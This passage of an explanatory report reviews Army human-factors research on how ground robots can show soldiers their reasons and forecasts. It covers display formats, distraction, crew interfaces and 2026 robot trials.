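The researchers had good reasons to begin indoors. In a simulation, they could show every participant the same ditch and make the robot fail at a chosen moment, whereas outdoors the weather and the robot's failures would vary from one person to the next. The ASM's software also could not yet choose a new goal in 2015, so the researchers would have had to delay a field test of the display or have a hidden operator drive the robot.

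Barber and colleagues make a similar argument about their own study. In a second task, the robot asked the soldiers which route it should take, and the simulation paused until they answered. The researchers included the pause so they could assess the design of the requests first and the burden of looking at them later.

One design showed each possible route in full, with its obstacles and end point, and the other showed only a short arrow in each direction. The soldiers chose the right route 72 percent of the time with the full routes and 55 percent with the arrows (p < 0.01). They rated their workload slightly higher with the full routes, at 16 out of 100 compared with 13. Showing soldiers where an action would lead helped them decide, which strengthens the case for forecasts.

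The soldiers took an average of 5.1 seconds to answer a request that showed full routes, and a route lasting about two and a half minutes included eight of these requests. If the simulation had kept running while they answered, they would have spent about 41 of those 150 seconds on the robot. Four of the 29 soldiers complained that the device had diverted their attention, though they hadn't been asked specifically about distraction.

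Barber and colleagues concluded that researchers need a balance of laboratory and outdoor studies. Simulation works well for initial screening, since someone who can't read an icon at a desk is unlikely to read it while walking. A good result at a desk means only that the display is worth testing outside. Simulation can also lead researchers to reject a useful feature, such as uncertainty markings, if participants have no decisions to make.

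Testing students first can lead researchers to set tasks that are too easy for soldiers. Barber and colleagues chose the three rates in their threat task from earlier research on undergraduates, but the soldiers found the task so easy that the rates did not produce the planned differences. Soldiers may have more attention to spare for a robot than students do, at least while seated.

### When more video helped and when it hurt

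Two studies of people who received video from robots reached opposite conclusions. Neither tested the display of a robot's reasons or forecasts, but together they suggest when extra information is worth having.

In *Is more information better?*, Ophir-Arbelle, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2013) studied 30 former infantry soldiers who had never operated unmanned vehicles. The researchers compared video from an aircraft alone with video from both an aircraft and a ground vehicle. In one scenario, adding the ground view helped participants identify things and work out where they were located. In the other, it improved identification and did not harm orientation. The researchers found no apparent drawback to the added view. Participants also made fewer false reports and found the task less mentally demanding, and their eye movements confirmed that they used both views.

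*Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017) tested the display with people on the move. Twenty-two men each walked two kilometres through a military training facility built to resemble a town, where they encountered civilians, suspects and mock explosive devices. Each man had a hand-held display, viewed with one eye, that showed a map of the route. One group also received images from a ground vehicle 20 to 50 metres ahead.

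The men with the images were slower to respond to threats and to orient themselves. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more difficulty paying attention to their surroundings. The images did the most harm when something happened that the vehicle's camera had not shown.

The most likely explanation for the difference is where the important events took place. Everything Ophir-Arbelle's participants had to identify was in the video, so a second view gave them more information. The walkers had to notice people and devices around them, and the vehicle's video drew their eyes away. This happened even though the video was highly relevant, since it showed the street they were about to enter.

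The ASM's display falls somewhere between the two. Its icons describe the robot rather than the street, so they can compete with the surroundings for a soldier's attention in the same way. But video keeps changing, while the action icon changes only when the robot does something different, so a soldier can ignore it the rest of the time. The ASM's basic display also included a camera view, which a soldier could be tempted to watch instead of the icons.

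*Close Target Reconnaissance* is a small study, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The researchers attribute the harm partly to the novelty of the technology and how they implemented it, and they recommend extra training and new squad roles. For example, one soldier could watch the robot while the others watched the street. That would limit the harm to one soldier, but the others would depend on that soldier to pass on the robot's reasons quickly and correctly.

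Both groups of walkers carried a display, so the study measured the effect of adding images to a map but not how much the map itself distracted them. The total distraction from giving a walking soldier a screen could be greater than the difference between the groups.

### Which kind of display suits someone on foot?

The Army was studying how to shrink robot displays well before the ASM project. *Scaling robotic displays*, a 2009 report by Redden and colleagues, describes the third in a series of experiments on smaller, lighter equipment for dismounted soldiers.

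*Robotic Displays for Dismounted Warfighters* (Oron-Gilad, Redden and Minkov, 2011) reports a field study at Fort Benning in which 31 soldiers used three display devices to drive a ground robot and to gather intelligence from an unmanned vehicle. The choice of device made no significant difference to driving, but it affected intelligence tasks that needed both video and a digital map. The researchers concluded that a hand-held device with a 4.3-inch video window was adequate for both jobs. They warned that helmet-mounted displays for one eye could be problematic and needed careful assessment before use on missions.

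If video is usable in a 4.3-inch window, three icons should fit comfortably on a hand-held device. But holding the device takes up a hand that the soldier may need for a weapon.

Boyce and colleagues also note that, in this study, soldiers' experience with video games was related to their performance on the active task but not on the passive one. Differences between students and soldiers might therefore matter more once people could command the ASM than they did when everyone only watched it.

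Boyce and colleagues imagined a screen mounted on the chest of a soldier's body armour, which would leave both hands free. No one seems to have tested the ASM's icons in that position. The soldier would have to look steeply down to see the screen, so each glance could be more disruptive than with any of the other options.

A robot that talks would let soldiers keep watching their surroundings. But in a 1999 field study by Glumm and colleagues, cited by Barber and colleagues, soldiers had better situation awareness with a visual display than with an auditory one, and described the visual information as easier to follow and recall. Soldiers can look at an icon when they have a moment, but they have to catch speech as the robot says it. Spoken reports would also compete with the radio and the rest of the squad.

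In Army field evaluations, displays that signal through touch on the torso have helped soldiers navigate while keeping both hands on their weapons and their eyes on their surroundings. A buzz on the left side is a natural way to indicate "left", but a poor way to explain that saving resources currently matters more than saving time.

The most promising display would probably combine vibration with the icons. A vibration could signal that the robot had changed its plan, and the icons could show why. The soldier would no longer need to keep checking the screen for changes and could wait for a safe moment to look. The vibrations would have to be rare enough that soldiers didn't learn to ignore them.

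Soldiers may also want some choice in how a robot reports. In Barber and colleagues' study, 17 of the 29 participants requested mostly text and 12 mostly images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most settled on a favourite early and kept to it whether the street was quiet or busy, but 25 used both formats at least once. Some who preferred text said it was quicker because it gave the number of threats, so they didn't have to count them. The ASM's blocks have a similar advantage.

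### From the squad's robot to vehicle crews

ARL's next large project on transparency was for people sitting inside armoured vehicles. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), two of whom had worked on the ASM, describe an interface for crews who would control one manned vehicle and two robotic ones. They based the interface on the SAT model and cited the ASM's at-a-glance module as an example of how to show a robot's changing goals.

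The team planned four additions to the crew's existing software, the Warfighter Machine Interface:

- a route planner that let the crew compare plans and see the trade-offs between them
- sound and touch cues that directed attention to new information
- a system that turned readings from a laser sensor into touch signals about the vehicle's surroundings
- guides that helped vehicles stay in formation

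The cues directly address the problem of relying on glances at a display. Perelman and colleagues argue that people miss changes when they watch several screens for long periods, and that a cue through another sense can alert them without giving them more to look at. They also wanted to rely less on the radio, because verbal messages clog the network.

The goal was to improve the crew's understanding of the robots' actions, intentions, goals and reasoning by at least 25 percent over the existing interface. A crew that starts by answering 60 percent of questions correctly would have to reach 75 percent, while one that starts at 85 percent could not improve by 25 percent even with a perfect score. The 2020 note explains the plan but gives no results.

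The note does add that, in the second ASM experiment, the robot's reasons made participants more confident in their own situation awareness, though reasons alone had not detectably improved it. If both findings are right, the motivator icon made people more confident without making them better informed, and a soldier in that position might look at the display too rarely. The note mentions the confidence finding only in passing, so it may be simplifying a more complicated result.

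Little of this design suits a soldier on foot. Each simulated crew station had three touchscreens, a steering yoke, pedals and a headset, and the crew could compare plans in detail because they didn't have to watch where they were walking. The touch and sound cues are the features most worth adapting.

The Warfighter Machine Interface did reach infantry in another form. In late 2020, four experimental robotic vehicles spent a month with a rifle platoon at Fort Benning. According to ExecutiveGov, operators used the interface on portable units made for people on foot to control the vehicles. Inside Defense reported that the platoon moved both with and without the vehicles, and that they proved more valuable than expected in defence. That assessment was of the vehicles, not the interface, and it is unclear whether the portable units included the new route planner or any of the other additions.

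### Augmented reality and the trials of 2026

Augmented-reality glasses could show a robot's information over the wearer's view, so the wearer wouldn't need to look down. In 2021, Tech Briefs described an Army experiment in which a small robot patrolled a real environment, compared its laser readings with earlier ones and displayed any physical changes in a human teammate's glasses. People could interpret the changes even when the robot used a lower-resolution sensor.

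The glasses showed what the robot had detected, which is level 1 information in the SAT model, but not what it planned to do or what it expected to happen next. The researchers hoped that people would later be able to tell the robot what a change meant, for example whether an enemy had caused it. Glasses also add a risk, because a symbol displayed in front of a doorway can hide someone standing there.

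The Army has since moved towards using robots alongside troops as a matter of course. Judson (2023), in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, reported on its plans for mixed units, and several trials followed in 2026:

- ARX Robotics, a European manufacturer, demonstrated its GEREON ground vehicles at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, the largest experiment so far in the Army's modernisation campaign, according to Singsit (2026), in *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials*.
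- In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested unmanned systems that could help troops breach obstacles with less exposure to danger, as Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reported.
- In December, Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reported that the Army would test supply-carrying robots at an event at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

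The robots at Camp Ripley will do the job once intended for the ASM. Cold weather would make any display harder to use, because small buttons are difficult to press with gloves on and snow adds to the glare.

There is no clear public evidence that any display issued to infantry or tested with them shows both a robot's reasons and its forecasts. The known examples let soldiers control a vehicle, watch its video or see what it has detected. Some military displays with unpublished details may do more.

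The gap is understandable while soldiers steer the robots themselves, because a driver already knows why the vehicle turned. However, Kane, McGurgan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-modal Interface for Natural Operator Teaming with Autonomous Robots (MINOTAUR)*, warn that remote control of a supply robot requires soldiers to keep their heads down, which tires them and reduces their situation awareness. A robot that finds its own way would let the soldier look up most of the time, but the soldier would then need explanations for the robot's turns.

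More layers of software would increase that need. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Rivet, which makes smart glasses, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones. If one of those robots made a detour, the soldier might have to find out why, and whether the agent had ordered it or the robot had chosen it.
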